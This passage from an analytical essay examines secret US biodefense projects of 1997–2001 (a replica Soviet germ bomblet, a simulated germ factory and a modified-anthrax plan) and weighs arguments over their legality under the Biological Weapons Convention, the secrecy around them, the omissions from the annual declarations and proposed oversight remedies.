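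Tucker's objection is much stronger against research on hypothetical superbugs than against the three projects of 1997–2001. State scientists had made the modified anthrax, and state engineers had designed the bomblet. The germ factory used commercial equipment because its planners were interested in people without a state laboratory. Petro and Carus also include crude attacks among the threats they want to test. Tucker's point is a good reason to spend most of the money on ordinary pathogens, as Okutani says the centre was doing three years later.

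Tucker's worry about mirror-imaging is harder to answer. Mirror-imaging means assuming that an adversary would solve a technical problem the way the analyst would. A laboratory can spend years defending against its own best idea while the enemy does something else. Okutani recounts that American and British planners had little solid intelligence during the Second World War and assumed that their enemies had made the same progress they had. One estimate considered it "safe to assume" that the Germans were further ahead with anthrax. Germany turned out to have no such programme, and the Japanese were dropping plague-infected fleas.

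Studying attack also did not reliably produce defences. By 1969 the United States had more than a thousand pounds of dry, lethal agent and few usable medical defences. The only successful vaccine from the wartime programme was for rinderpest, a cattle disease, and researchers developed it before anyone studied the virus as a weapon. This history counts against the broad principle of 1942, but it does not refute the narrower claim that a particular vaccine needs testing against a particular strain.

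Colonel Gerald Parker, who directed the relevant DHS programme, based his reply on that narrower claim. Tucker quotes him as saying that the centre would not make organisms more dangerous for "'what-if' type studies". It might evaluate a modified pathogen only if validated information indicated that somebody had already made one and that American defences might be vulnerable to it. Requiring such intelligence before an experiment removes much of the guesswork, and the recreated Russian anthrax would probably have met this requirement.

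Other official statements were less restrained. Penrose Albright, an assistant secretary at DHS, said in April 2004 that the government was thinking through possible genetic modifications "so we can get ahead of the emerging threat". He may have meant work on paper, in which case he and Parker agreed. The first risk assessment largely followed Parker's rule, since its only enhanced agent was a drug-resistant bacterium of a kind that, on the available evidence, somebody had already created. But Okutani reports that later assessments would add more enhanced agents, including some that a laboratory might synthesize from scratch. Including an agent in a computer model is not the same as making it, but a system that uses experiments to fill gaps in the model could make the rule somewhat harder to follow.

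Tucker's remaining concern was theft. He thought the greatest danger came from trusted insiders, who could carry a culture out of a laboratory in a small plastic vial. A one-gram limit offers little protection because a thief can grow more. Tucker noted in 2004 that the quality of the anthrax in the letters pointed to someone with experience inside the biodefense programme. Four years later the government accused Bruce Ivins, a senior army biodefense scientist at Fort Detrick, of sending the letters. Harris (2008), writing in The New York Times, cited genetic analysis that traced the powder to a formulation first made at Fort Detrick, and warned that the programme risked creating the threat it was supposed to fight. Ivins died before any trial, so no court tested the accusation.

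Even if the accusation was correct, it applies to more than threat assessment. Laboratories also need live anthrax to test vaccines, and Tucker did not propose stopping that work. The germ factory and the bomblet tests involved no dangerous microbes for an insider to steal, although people could still take away what they had learned. Recreating a vaccine-resistant strain is riskier because the usual protection might fail against it if it were stolen. The case for recreating it depends on how likely it is that an enemy is turning the strain into a weapon, and the CIA had no specific report that one was.

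Tucker accepted that experiments of this kind might occasionally be necessary, to test standard drugs or vaccines against engineered pathogens that other countries had already developed. They would need special authorization from the president after a review by several agencies. He preferred developing drugs that work against many microbes at once and an industry able to produce a countermeasure within weeks or months of a new germ appearing, which would reduce the need to guess what an enemy might make. But these alternatives would not help soldiers who had to rely on the vaccine they had already received, which was the Pentagon's concern in 2001.

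### The centre's present work

NBACC now combines threat characterization with forensic investigation and help during outbreaks. DHS's *National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center*, a web page archived in 2020, lists support for intelligence assessments, preparedness planning and emergency response among its tasks, and mentions research on COVID-19. During the Ebola epidemic of 2014, its scientists tested how long the virus stays active on different surfaces. This work is useful and needs much the same high-containment laboratories as research on weapons.

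The first Trump administration proposed closing the centre in 2018, but it stayed open. The FBI relies on the centre's forensic laboratory, and a *Budget Brief* on federal spending for 2026 records an agreement to provide up to $21.84 million for the bureau's role there. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the agenda for characterization research still came mainly from the results of the bioterrorism risk assessment and the gaps it exposed. Most of the research is unclassified, but the characterization laboratories are in a secure facility and some of their results remain secret.

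## The case that the experiments broke the treaty

Few of the critics accused the United States of planning germ warfare. The biologist Barbara Hatch Rosenberg chaired a working group on biological weapons at the Federation of American Scientists. She told The American Prospect, in its sidebar to *The Invisible Enemy*, that she did not believe the country intended to develop or possess offensive weapons. She thought the treaty permitted the germ factory and the anthrax plan as defensive research, but not the CIA's bomblet, because it was a potential means of delivering germs.

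On this view, Article I bans some objects regardless of their owner's purpose, and the CIA had built one. If that is right, the agency's lawyers did not settle whether it had broken the treaty when they found that its intent was defensive.

### The clause on weapons

Article I makes an exception for protective work with germs and toxins, but not for weapons or means of delivery. Enemark argues that negotiators choose treaty language carefully, so the difference must be deliberate. A member may keep anthrax for a vaccine trial but not an anthrax bomb for any reason.

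The ban on delivery devices was also unconditional for a practical reason. James Leonard, the treaty's chief American negotiator, explained that countries could otherwise have built the components of an entire weapon in the name of defence. Nine non-governmental organisations took the same position in a draft code of conduct for biodefense, which they gave to BWC members in November 2002. *Defending Against Biodefence* (Rosenberg 2003) reproduces the draft with comments. The organisations pointed out that germs have many innocent uses, while most delivery systems for hostile use have none. They also feared that a state under pressure in a war might use a weapon it had acquired for some other reason.

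The defence relies on the end of the clause, which bans only devices "designed to use" germs or toxins "for hostile purposes" or in war, whereas the CIA built its bomblet to take measurements. Enemark replies that "designed" refers to how the object is engineered, not to what its user intends. A rifle used to stir paint is still designed to shoot. In the draft code, "designed for" hostile use similarly meant having a design appropriate for it.

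The rifle example fits a genuine Soviet bomblet better than it fits the replica. Soviet engineers designed the original for war, and a CIA scientist's later use of it could not change that. On the strict reading, the agency would have broken the ban on acquiring weapons if its spies had managed to buy one. The case against the replica is less clear, because its makers wanted a test article. But they deliberately copied a weapon, and they would have learned little from the tests if the copy had not spread its contents much as the original did. The critics' reading of "designed" therefore seems more natural, although the wording leaves room for another.

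The words "for hostile purposes" must still exclude some equipment from the ban. Laboratories spray germs and simulants to test detectors and masks, and nobody thinks the treaty bans the sprayers. The draft code accepted contained, bench-scale releases for detection, prevention or treatment. Unlike a bench sprayer, a bomblet made to fall from a warhead has features that suit it to an attack, so the strict reading can ban the bomblet and still allow ordinary defensive work.

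It would also bar even a museum run by a member government from keeping an old germ bomb, an awkward consequence that Enemark accepts. By the same logic, an army could not keep a captured enemy bomb for study. A defender of the experiments could fairly doubt that the negotiators meant to go so far, and might add that Article II lets members divert weapons to peaceful purposes instead of destroying them, and that studying a bomb to defend against it is peaceful. But converting a weapon to another use fits the word "divert" more naturally than keeping it as a working example does.

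### The missing fuse

Intelligence officials also said that the model could not have served as a weapon because it lacked a fuse and other parts. This defense is weaker than it appears, because Article I also covers "equipment" and "means of delivery." The parts of a bomb that spread germs are separate from the fuse that sets it off.

Rosenberg infers from the account of the tests in *Germs* that somebody must have detonated the bomblet to test how it dispersed a simulant, with an external trigger if not with its own fuse. Officials did tell Miller and colleagues that the experiments measured dissemination. So whatever the model lacked, it could apparently disperse its contents, which is what makes a germ bomb dangerous.

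The critics also have difficulty deciding how complete a model bomb must be before the treaty bans it. If the treaty bans every partial model, it might ban an empty casing that could not spread anything. A more workable test would be whether the object can deliver germs the way the weapon does. The CIA's model probably fails that test, but a confident answer would require a list of its parts, which remains secret.

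The number of devices could matter too. Rosenberg reports an unnamed source's claim that the separate Defense Department project at Edgewood Arsenal made hundreds of bomblets. No public evidence confirms this. If the claim is true, the Edgewood project would be much harder to defend than the building of a single model, although repeated tests do use up devices.

### What the drafters changed

Both sides can draw support from the treaty's drafting history. In an August 1968 working paper, quoted by Leitenberg, the British government proposed banning research aimed at producing germ weapons. It also wanted any research that might give rise to allegations to be open to civilian medical or health authorities and, if required, to international investigation. The British draft treaty of July 1969 kept the ban on research, but the American and Soviet drafters then dropped it.

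The government can reasonably infer that a state does not break the treaty merely by researching germ weapons, because the negotiators had a proposed ban on some such research and left it out. But the final text forbids members to "develop" or "produce" a weapon, and the CIA did more than study reports of the Soviet bomblet. Leitenberg cites a US National Science Foundation definition of development that includes the "design and development of prototypes", though it has no standing in international law. He also mentions a suggestion, which he finds plausible, that research becomes development when experimenters combine an agent with a munition or dispersal device, presumably even if they use a simulant. By that standard, the bomblet tests were development.

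The negotiators also changed the clause on equipment. The British draft would have banned "ancillary equipment or vectors the purpose of which is to facilitate the use" of germs for hostile ends. The final text refers to equipment "designed to use" them. The change from "purpose" to "designed" supports Enemark's view that the clause concerns the object and not the motive. But the final wording is also narrower, which helps to defend the germ factory, since a fermenter could facilitate the use of germs without itself using them. Neither Leitenberg nor Enemark explains why the negotiators changed these words, so the comparison is suggestive at most.

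### How the US government read the treaty in 1975

Better evidence of the American understanding comes from December 1975. Treaty members had until the 26th of that month to destroy their germ weapons or convert them to peaceful use. In a memorandum called *United States Compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention* (1975), Robert Ingersoll, the deputy secretary of state, proposed that the heads of federal agencies certify their compliance to President Ford. He attached the agencies' agreed list of activities that the clause on peaceful purposes would permit. Officials would judge case by case which types and quantities of germs a project needed.

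Brent Scowcroft, Ford's national security adviser, endorsed the plan in a memorandum to the president with the same title (1975), and Ford initialled his approval. Agencies that kept germs or toxins had to certify that they held their entire stocks only for the permitted peaceful purposes. They also had to certify that they had destroyed any weapons and means of delivery or diverted them to peaceful purposes.

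The Ford administration thus applied one rule to germs and another to bombs, much as Enemark and Rosenberg do. It did so in 1975, the year the treaty took effect, when no particular project needed defending, so its reading is more persuasive than an opinion written to clear an experiment. A defender of the experiments could fairly answer that the certification dealt with old stocks and that nobody was thinking about replicas at the time. But the defender would still lack any early American statement that a member could build a delivery device for defence.

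On 23 December, Scowcroft then sent the agencies guidance usually called the Scowcroft memorandum. It permitted activities to protect people, animals, plants and equipment "from the effects of exposure" to germs and toxins, including the vulnerability studies that defenders of the later projects could cite. *Preventing the Hostile Use of Biotechnology* (2002), published in the Harvard Sussex Program's quarterly *CBW Conventions Bulletin*, argued that parts of the newer American programme "clearly go well beyond" Scowcroft's limits. Tucker reached the same conclusion about the secret threat-assessment studies of the late 1990s.

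"Clearly" is too strong for the anthrax plan, which could be considered a vulnerability study. The judgment fits the bomblet much better, since none of Scowcroft's examples resembles a munition. But the memorandum was an internal government instruction, so an agency that ignored it would not automatically have broken the treaty. The government would still need to explain why it had changed its mind about what the treaty allowed.

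Officials were still drawing a similar line in 1989. Rosenberg quotes an environmental impact statement from that year as saying that the Defense Department's programme "does not include the development of any weapons, even defensive ones". In May 1989 Colonel David Huxsoll, who commanded the army's main biodefense laboratory, told a Senate committee that anyone making a weapon would have to work on stability, dissemination and delivery systems, and that the treaty "clearly prohibited" these activities. Leitenberg notes that the Pentagon had to clear the testimony in advance. The treaty binds the United States as a whole, including the CIA, even though the agency could reply that neither statement concerned its own work. In 1975 the State Department had wanted certificates from all federal agencies.

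### The dispute over Clear Vision

In the late 1990s, the CIA's lawyers approved the bomblet, and several departments then cleared it in a joint assessment led by a White House lawyer. According to Leitenberg, a legal adviser at the State Department objected but was in the minority.

When the argument resumed in 2000, Miller and colleagues report, a State Department official insisted that the ban on developing or acquiring "weapons" covered even a partial model, whatever the rationale. Another official put it more bluntly: "A bomb is a bomb is a bomb." The dispute was still unresolved when the CIA closed the project, although the agency was ready to argue over the interpretation again. Rosenberg counts three occasions between mid-1999 and early 2001 when someone questioned the bomblet's legality. None of these accounts makes clear whether the same State Department official objected each time.

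The joint assessment deserves some weight because the CIA did not review its own work alone. But the government has not published the reasoning behind it. Officials told the reporters only that the lawyers had found the work defensive and therefore allowed. That does not answer the argument that the clause on weapons has no defensive exception.

The State Department dissent also mattered because it came from inside the department's legal office, which, Scowcroft noted in his 1975 memorandum, "is responsible for interpreting U.S. treaty obligations". If that was still true 25 years later, the White House had cleared the project despite an objection from someone in the office with the best claim to decide whether it was legal. But one adviser's opinion is not necessarily the department's, and no source records a formal State Department ruling. Some who supported the bomblet were also uneasy.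 A senior official who had been briefed on it recalled that it was "pressing how far you go before you do something illegal or immoral".

Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which specialised in such treaties, was less equivocal. The day after the disclosure, she told The New York Times that the official reading was a "gross misrepresentation" that "risks doing serious violence" to the convention, according to Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*. Her former job makes this a serious objection, but the quoted remarks include her conclusion but not her reasoning. Enemark makes the argument more fully.

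A later protest came from three people with different experience of the subject. Leitenberg had studied it since 1970, Leonard had led the treaty negotiations for the United States, and Richard Spertzel had worked at the army's biodefense laboratory before becoming the United Nations' chief biological weapons inspector in Iraq. *Biodefense crossing the line* (Leitenberg, Leonard and Spertzel, 2004) started from a lecture that George Korch gave that February. Korch was deputy director of NBACC, the threat-assessment centre that the government set up after the anthrax letters, and he had summarised the centre's tasks as "Acquire, Grow, Modify, Store, Stabilize, Package, Disperse". Enemark observes that the same words would describe an offensive programme.

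The three authors were worried about the new centre, so their article is not a verdict on Clear Vision. Leonard, one of the three, had thought in 2001 that the projects were lawful as the reporters described them to him, but a standing programme to package and disperse threat agents evidently troubled him more.

### The germ factory and the modified anthrax

The critics have a weaker case against Bacchus, the germ factory. Enemark tries to apply the treaty's clause on equipment. He notes that the plant's dried particles measured one to five microns, a size people can inhale, and argues that the United States had in effect assembled everything needed to make a biological weapon except the dangerous microbe. Leitenberg adds that the team reached this size by a method other than milling.

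These details make the plant look more like a weapons plant and less like a brewery, but its equipment was still for producing germs, not for using them. Bacchus was probably lawful as run, though the case against it would have been much stronger if its staff had put anthrax in the fermenters, because a test of procurement and detection could hardly justify two pounds of it.

The anthrax plan raises a different problem. Purpose does count for germs, so the argument is about how much evidence of a threat a government needs. Enemark quotes Susan Wright, who argues that without evidence of a threat from an engineered microbe there is "no reasonable justification" for developing it. Her example was a cowpox strain that attacks the immune system. The modified anthrax already existed in Russia, so it was not hypothetical in that way, but the CIA had no specific report of anyone turning it into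 a weapon. The treaty does not specify which of these facts should decide the matter.

Even the organisations behind the draft code treated new pathogens less severely than bombs. They regarded a delivery device as prohibited outright, but called constructing novel agents for threat assessment incompatible with the treaty's "spirit and intent" and urged governments to renounce it. They also defined a novel agent as one that did not previously exist, which excluded the Russian strain because it already existed.

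Enemark still has doubts about Jefferson, because he thinks some doubt must remain whenever people linked to the military make anthrax resistant to the countermeasure most likely to be used against it. In 1989, Huxsoll had similarly called it "absurd" to create disease-causing organisms just to test therapies. His remark is a better argument that the experiment was unwise than that it was illegal.

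The United States had not made the strain by the time of the disclosure, so it had at most planned a violation. If the Pentagon later made a gram or less and tested the vaccine against it, the work was probably lawful. Keeping the culture after the tests would need a separate justification, because Article I also restricts what a member may "retain".

Raymond Zilinskas, a biological weapons specialist at the Monterey Institute of International Studies, told The American Prospect that the treaty permits this kind of research if a government carries it out openly and reports it. Article I does not contain that condition. The annual declarations are politically but not legally binding, so leaving a lawful experiment out of them would not make it a breach of the ban. If the clause on weapons has no exception, declaring the bomblet would not have made it lawful either.

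### Why no body has ruled

No court or international agency has the job of settling these arguments. *Chemical and biological warfare*, a chapter by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes the BWC as the only global ban on possessing a class of weapons of mass destruction that has no institutional mechanism for verification and compliance.

The treaty's members can agree on what its terms mean at their review conferences. Nicholas Sims of the London School of Economics, writing in the *CBW Conventions Bulletin* in September 2001, counted this among the conferences' main informal functions. But the conferences work by consensus, so the United States could block an interpretation that condemned its own project. Sims proposed a standing committee to look after the treaty between conferences, with power to create a panel of legal advisers, but it too would have worked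 by consensus. At the review conference that November and December, Brazil proposed paying special attention to ambiguous programmes, with consultations and inspections where necessary, but according to Leitenberg the proposal did not reach the draft final declaration.

Paris (2002) notes that Article VI lets a member that finds another in breach make a formal complaint to the Security Council, so neither Rosenberg's working group nor a dissenting American official could have filed one. A government that complained would have needed evidence about a device whose design was secret, and the United States could have vetoed an investigation.

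American courts were an unpromising alternative. The federal statute on biological weapons exempts delivery systems made for protective purposes, and the *Bulletin*'s editorial doubted whether the criminal law applied to acts of state. Prosecutors would also have had to charge officials whose lawyers had told them the work was legal.

The working group that members created in 2022 may eventually lead to something better. Leonardo Bencini, who presided over that year's review conference, said that no issue would be excluded, including compliance (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2024). But the group's task is to design measures for the future, and it has no mandate to judge old cases.

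Leonard did not expect a ruling to matter much. He told Brugger in 2001 that arguable, marginal treaty violations "don't really become big issues" unless some party takes them up for extraneous reasons.

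## The case that secrecy was the mistake

James Leonard objected mainly to the government's secrecy about the projects. He told Miller and colleagues in 2001 that scientists and the public should be able to scrutinize the work, because disclosure is important evidence that a country is acting with a "clean heart". Other members of the treaty cannot observe a programme's purpose directly, but openness lets them compare its activities with its stated purpose.

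Leonard also doubted that the lawyers' work would matter much once the projects became public. When someone exposes a secret programme, he said, others tend to ignore the fine distinctions and choose the harshest interpretation, a "vulgarization of what has been done". A foreign ministry that learned of the device from a newspaper had no drawings to help it distinguish a partial model from a bomb. Leonard worried, too, about the example the United States was setting, and asked, "If we're not open, who's going to be open?"

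Elisa Harris, a University of Maryland researcher who had served in the Clinton administration, took a similar view of the anthrax plan in *Research Not to be Hidden*. She discussed it alongside the original Russian work and an Australian experiment in which scientists looking for a way to sterilize mice had discovered how somebody might make a highly lethal agent. She argued that none of this violated the treaty but that all of it raised legitimate concerns.

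Her Russian example shows that openness has limits. The Russians had published their work, but Harris still wanted to know whether such a strain could arise in nature and why they had not shared a sample. But publication had let outsiders ask specific questions, which no foreign government could have done about Washington's bomblet before September 2001.

Tucker explained how concealment could do harm even if the work was harmless. He described a "biological security dilemma", in which one state's defensive steps make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. Because intentions are hard to judge, cautious governments react to what a rival is able to do. Secrecy removes some of the little evidence they have about intentions, so they give capability even more weight. Meselson feared a similar effect, writing that if general facts about biodefense emerge only through leaks, governments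 elsewhere may find it easier to argue for provocative or prohibited programmes of their own.

However, openness does not guarantee belief. Enemark quotes the Soviet defector Ken Alibek, who said he and his colleagues "didn't believe a word" of Nixon's public renunciation in 1969, even though the United States went on to destroy its stockpile. A government determined to think the worst can treat any disclosure as a cover story. Leonard's argument is stronger when applied to the many governments that have not made up their minds.

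The American programme's history suggests that openness need not ruin a defence. According to Tucker, US threat-assessment studies were unclassified for about two decades after the country joined the treaty, and the army described them to Congress in detailed annual reports. *Structuring Biodefense* (Okutani 2007) finds that this unclassified programme improved the country's medical defences, while the secret programme before 1969 had produced weapons and few medical defences. The comparison is not quite fair, because the older programme was trying to make weapons, but it does show that useful biodefense work went on for years without much concealment.

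### What the annual declarations left out

The United States could have disclosed the projects in its annual declarations under the confidence-building measures (CBMs). Enemark notes that none of the three appeared there before the reporters revealed them. In *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, Milton Leitenberg argues that they should have been included under the criteria for the declarations.

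The dates make this charge stronger for some projects than for others. Returns were due each April for the year before, so the government had two chances to mention the germ factory, which ran in November 1999 and August 2000, and at least two to mention the bomblet. But the Defense Intelligence Agency took over the anthrax plan in early 2001, and the return for that year was not due until April 2002. Although the wider Project Jefferson had been under way since 1997, the government had not yet missed a deadline for the anthrax experiment, which caused the alarm, by the time of the disclosure.

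Leitenberg found that the United States had also not declared three aerosol test chambers, sealed spaces in which researchers release a fine mist and study how it behaves. The army's Edgewood Arsenal in Maryland began using two of them around 1992. They had apparently been built for explosive tests of chemical munitions, and had volumes of 70 and 155 cubic metres, the larger roughly the size of a small apartment. Researchers were to study the spread of simulants first and pathogens later. The third chamber, at the Nevada Test Site, came into use in about 1998 or 1999, and its size and research programme are unknown.

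The Australia Group, an association of governments that coordinate their export controls, applies those controls to aerosol chambers of 1 cubic metre or more. The draft protocol to the treaty would have required members to declare any chamber of 5 cubic metres or more, and any chamber used for explosive aerosol tests, whatever its size. Neither threshold makes a large chamber unlawful. The first determines which exports need control, and the second never took effect. But the American chambers were far above both thresholds, which show what kind of equipment governments thought worth watching in other countries.

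The chambers were not classified, so national security does not explain why they were missing from the declarations to treaty members. The Los Angeles Times commentary *US GE weapons offensive* cites an obscure part of the Energy Department's annual report that mentioned at least three large installations for this kind of work, apparently the same chambers. If so, the government had disclosed them to anyone who read that report, but not to the treaty members. The omission looks more like a narrow reading of the form, or carelessness, than a plan to hide the chambers.

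The form is easy to read narrowly. Governments fill in a separate entry for each facility that has "a substantial proportion of its resources" devoted to the national biodefense programme. Battelle, which tested the bomblet, was a large contractor with many other clients, and the Nevada Test Site existed mainly for other purposes, so either could be left off the form. Under this wording, a government would have to list a small laboratory that did only vaccine research but not a more sensitive project inside a huge institution. Leitenberg says only that the US government was "apparently" relying on this phrase, so the explanation is his inference.

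Even if he is right, the phrase covers only part of the omission, because it limits the entries for individual facilities but not the summary of the programme's principal work. Officials could say that a germ factory costing less than $2 million was too small to count as principal work. They would have more trouble saying that about a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, because cost is a poor measure of what other members would want to know.

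Tucker writes that the Bush administration defended the omissions differently, seeming to imply that the declarations covered only the Defense Department and not the CIA or other agencies. That might explain why the CIA's bomblet was left out, but it cannot explain the omission of the germ factory, which a Pentagon agency built.

Tucker also saw a danger that the same reasoning would be extended from the declarations to the treaty itself. Leitenberg cites a document in which it already had been. British and American military officials met in London in November 2000 to discuss non-lethal weapons, and their report stated that the relevant treaties, including the BWC, did not apply to the US Departments of Justice or Energy. It recommended arrangements with those departments for promising technologies that the Pentagon was not allowed to pursue. Leitenberg reasonably calls the idea that the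 treaty binds only one department "ludicrous". But the report was about a different class of weapons, and it does not show that anyone used this argument to approve the three projects.

The omissions were especially awkward because the United States had long presented its own declarations as the standard for other countries. Tucker thinks the omissions damaged US credibility about the whole biodefense programme. A reader who learns that a declaration left out a germ factory cannot know what else is missing. Tucker adds that some people suspected the government of avoiding scrutiny because it knew the work was legally doubtful. Declaring the work on time, even in a few lines, would have made that suspicion harder to sustain.

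### Who knew inside the government

Secrecy also kept the projects from people in Washington whose job was to ask questions about them. President Clinton was intensely interested in germ weapons, but former officials told Miller and colleagues that nobody ever briefed him on the programmes under way or planned. According to Leitenberg, the National Security Council staff member responsible for chemical and biological weapons did not know about two of the three projects, and the council had learned only of the bomblet.

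The CIA's statement that it had briefed the council's staff does not contradict this, because the agency was speaking only of its own work. Its claim to have briefed Congress is harder to reconcile with Tucker's account, in which the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies changed the long-standing policy of openness without informing Congress. Both could be true if a few members heard about particular projects but nobody told Congress that the policy had changed.

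Tucker described a system in which each agency judged whether the work it wanted to do complied with the treaty. The Defense Department had a Compliance Review Group, but it did not answer to the National Security Council or to the State Department, which takes the lead in interpreting arms-control treaties. Tucker thought that lawyers in an agency with a budget at stake might come under pressure to find loopholes. He did not show that this happened in 2001, but the arrangement gave outsiders little reason to rely on the lawyers' conclusions.

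Others noticed the same gap. Meselson wanted a high-level group with the authority to watch every secret defensive project and the expertise to judge whether each was legitimate, useful and safe. The Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg proposed "entrusted transparency" in 2001 Senate testimony quoted by Enemark. Under this arrangement, the executive and Congress would oversee such studies on the public's behalf. He wanted to reassure people abroad and to catch careless projects whose managers had not considered how the work could harm the country's reputation.

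In March 2004 the Bush administration did announce a new board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, but its purpose was to advise on biological research that somebody might misuse. Tucker points out that the board had no binding authority and that its mandate excluded government research that was classified from the start. Because of that exclusion, the board could not have reviewed Clear Vision.

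### What disclosure could give away

The officials who kept the projects secret had a reasonable argument, because defensive research looks for weaknesses that an enemy would like to know about. According to Miller et al., many national security officials under both Clinton and Bush told colleagues that international declarations and inspections would give adversaries a "road map" to the country's most serious vulnerabilities. Government Executive's *Scientist defends federal bioweapons research* (2003) reports a narrower point that Stephen Rademaker, an assistant secretary of state, made in November 2002. He was concerned that the draft protocol would have made the United States declare agents it had created for biodefense research, which could help its enemies.

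This argument is strongest for the experiments' results. If the American vaccine had failed against the Russian strain, a published report would have shown an enemy which anthrax to use against vaccinated soldiers, and developing a better vaccine would have taken years. If the Nevada plant had given off no detectable signs, that finding would have been useful to people planning a real one. Even Leitenberg, who criticizes the omissions at length, wants technical information kept secret. He is appalled that the government declassified reports from the old offensive programme, some with detailed production methods for very dangerous germs, and sold them cheaply to buyers at home and abroad until it began withdrawing them in 2002.

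It is less clear that the mere existence of the projects was so sensitive. The Pentagon had asked the Russians for a sample of their anthrax, so they already knew that the United States was worried about the strain. Announcing a test would have revealed little more. The case for hiding the bomblet is stronger, because an announcement might have alerted the country trying to buy one that the CIA knew of the attempt, and put a source at risk.

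The germ factory's builders wanted to see whether anyone would notice them, so announcing the plant in advance would have spoiled the experiment. Even the ordinary declaration for 1999, due in April 2000, would have come between the two runs. But this reason for secrecy no longer applied in April 2001, eight months after the second run, and the plant could have been declared then. The Pentagon let journalists tour it later that year, which suggests that it did not think the plant's existence was much of a secret by then.

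So the case for secrecy supports withholding results and some technical details, and perhaps delaying the announcement of a project. It gives much less support to omitting the work from the declarations entirely for years.

### Secrecy and the draft protocol

The same concern about vulnerabilities came up in the negotiations over the draft protocol. *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, in Issues in Science and Technology, summarizes the compromise text that the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, proposed in April 2001. Members would have had to declare the biodefense and biotechnology facilities most easily diverted to weapons work. Inspectors would have visited some of these at random to check the declarations, and a member could have requested a short-notice investigation of any suspected site, declared or not. Miller and colleagues expected the sites open to inspection to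 include the Battelle laboratory in West Jefferson, Ohio, which was chosen to make the modified anthrax.

The Bush administration rejected the protocol text that July. In a statement that Dando and Whitby quote, it argued that the protocol would not improve anyone's ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter cheats, and "would put national security and confidential business information at risk". Six weeks later the Times revealed the three projects, and people asked whether the government had rejected the protocol to protect them.

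Anonymous officials said that the secret research had influenced the US decision to reject the protocol. Victoria Clarke denied this at the Pentagon, but the first fault she found in the protocol was that "it would make it very hard to do biodefense", as Disarmament Diplomacy's *Controversial US Biological Warfare Research* (2001) records. The chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, had been more open before the story broke. According to the Los Angeles Times commentary, he told Congress in July that more than one agency did biological work that could appear ambiguous, and that these agencies had objected to certain monitoring measures to protect their interests. Two weeks later he announced in Geneva that the United States would not continue negotiating.

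*Scientists Trade Bioweapon Barbs* (2003) reports that two university scientists went further, suggesting that the administration had abandoned the protocol mainly to hide illicit research. Alan Zelicoff, a senior scientist at Sandia National Laboratory, called this an "ugly exercise". He said the government had rejected the protocol because the risk of losing sensitive national security and business information far outweighed its benefits. He also said he knew of no illegal work in the biodefense programme and would make it public if he did.

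Zelicoff replied that the secrets were not illegal, but he did not deny that protecting secrets was a reason for the decision. The official American statement gave the same reason, and Mahley's testimony suggests it too. There is therefore good evidence that the government wanted to shield classified biodefense work from inspectors. The evidence that anyone had these three projects in mind is much weaker, and there is no good evidence that officials rejected the protocol because they believed they were breaking the treaty.

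The administration also had an objection unrelated to its own secrets, which was that inspectors could not reliably tell weapons work from civilian biology. Harris concedes that the Clinton administration had agreed that verification in this strict sense was impossible. It had supported a protocol anyway, to make cheating more costly and risky. Meselson similarly thought inspections were valuable because they would make a government less confident that it could hide a programme for long. He also asked how, without a protocol, the United States would persuade others that it was not developing such weapons itself, a question that became more pressing after September 2001.

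### Tucker's remedies

In 2004 Tucker proposed a way to keep sensitive details secret without hiding whole projects. The United States would list all its biodefense activities, including the classified ones, in its annual declaration, but leave out technical details that could help terrorists or hostile states. Projects would be open by default, and an agency that wanted to classify one would have to justify doing so. Officials would also explain publicly why the experiment was needed and why they were withholding part of it. Harris and Steinbruner (2005), in *Scientific Openness and National Security After 9-11*, likewise favour a formal system with specific criteria for restricting or classifying research, because they doubt that scientists' self-governance will be enough.

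Such a list would have met most of Leonard's objection with little downside. But other governments could not check that it was complete, and Enemark warns that a government can redefine its national security interests at short notice to hide whatever it likes. A short description can also cause alarm. Ruppe (2004), in *Proposed U.S. Biological Research Could Challenge Treaty Restrictions, Experts Charge*, reported on an official presentation about the new threat-assessment centre at Fort Detrick. The presentation outlined possible work on new agents and delivery devices without technical details, as an entry in Tucker's list might, and some arms-control experts concluded that the work could violate the treaty. The proposal therefore needs Tucker's requirement that officials also explain their reasons.

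Tucker's second remedy was to do threat assessment jointly with allies such as Britain, Canada, France and Germany, and with Sweden, which was then outside NATO. Foreign scientists inside a project could object to it, and their governments could vouch for it. The United States already did some joint research case by case, but he wanted a formal system with proper oversight. But these countries were among the least likely to suspect the United States. A government that distrusted the United States might not have been much reassured by British approval, particularly when British and American officials had together written the report on non-lethal weapons. Russian participation would have carried more weight, but Russia kept its military biodefense sites closed to Western scientists.

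Tucker's third proposal was to stop agencies from reviewing their own compliance. A board with members from the State and Defense Departments, the CIA and others would review every project, including those the government did not acknowledge. Agencies would report their classified work in detail to the congressional intelligence committees, which could hold closed hearings on it each year. He also wanted legal protection for scientists who reported violations.

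A board like this would have been an improvement because it would have heard about the germ factory. It probably would not have stopped the bomblet, since the departments that reviewed Clear Vision approved it despite the State Department's objection. Tucker recognized that officials from different agencies can collude or act in bad faith, especially in great secrecy. His example was the memorandum in which the Justice Department argued that the president could disregard laws and treaties against torture. A secret review, however rigorous, also gives foreign governments only another assurance that they cannot check.

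The United States seems to have adopted little of this in the years that followed. Enemark (2006) cited the government's online publication of its 2004 declaration as a recent sign of greater openness. That helped journalists and independent scientists, but publishing a declaration does not add the classified projects to it. Complaints about oversight also continued, and Kahn (2007) questioned whether the Department of Homeland Security, a new and unwieldy agency, should be in charge of biodefense research.

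The declarations have changed less than Tucker hoped. A speaker at a 2025 meeting, transcribed by the United Nations, reminded members that they are still the convention's only formal tool for transparency. *BWC confidence-building measures*, a study based on interviews with 53 experts, 38 of them from national delegations, found that doubts about whether returns are complete and accurate still limit their value. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit, members have revised the forms twice, most recently in 2011. The facility form still has the same limit. CBW Events (2025) finds few specific proposals in the current talks for changing the declarations, although Russia has suggested amendments to the forms.

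## Whether outsiders can tell defensive from offensive work

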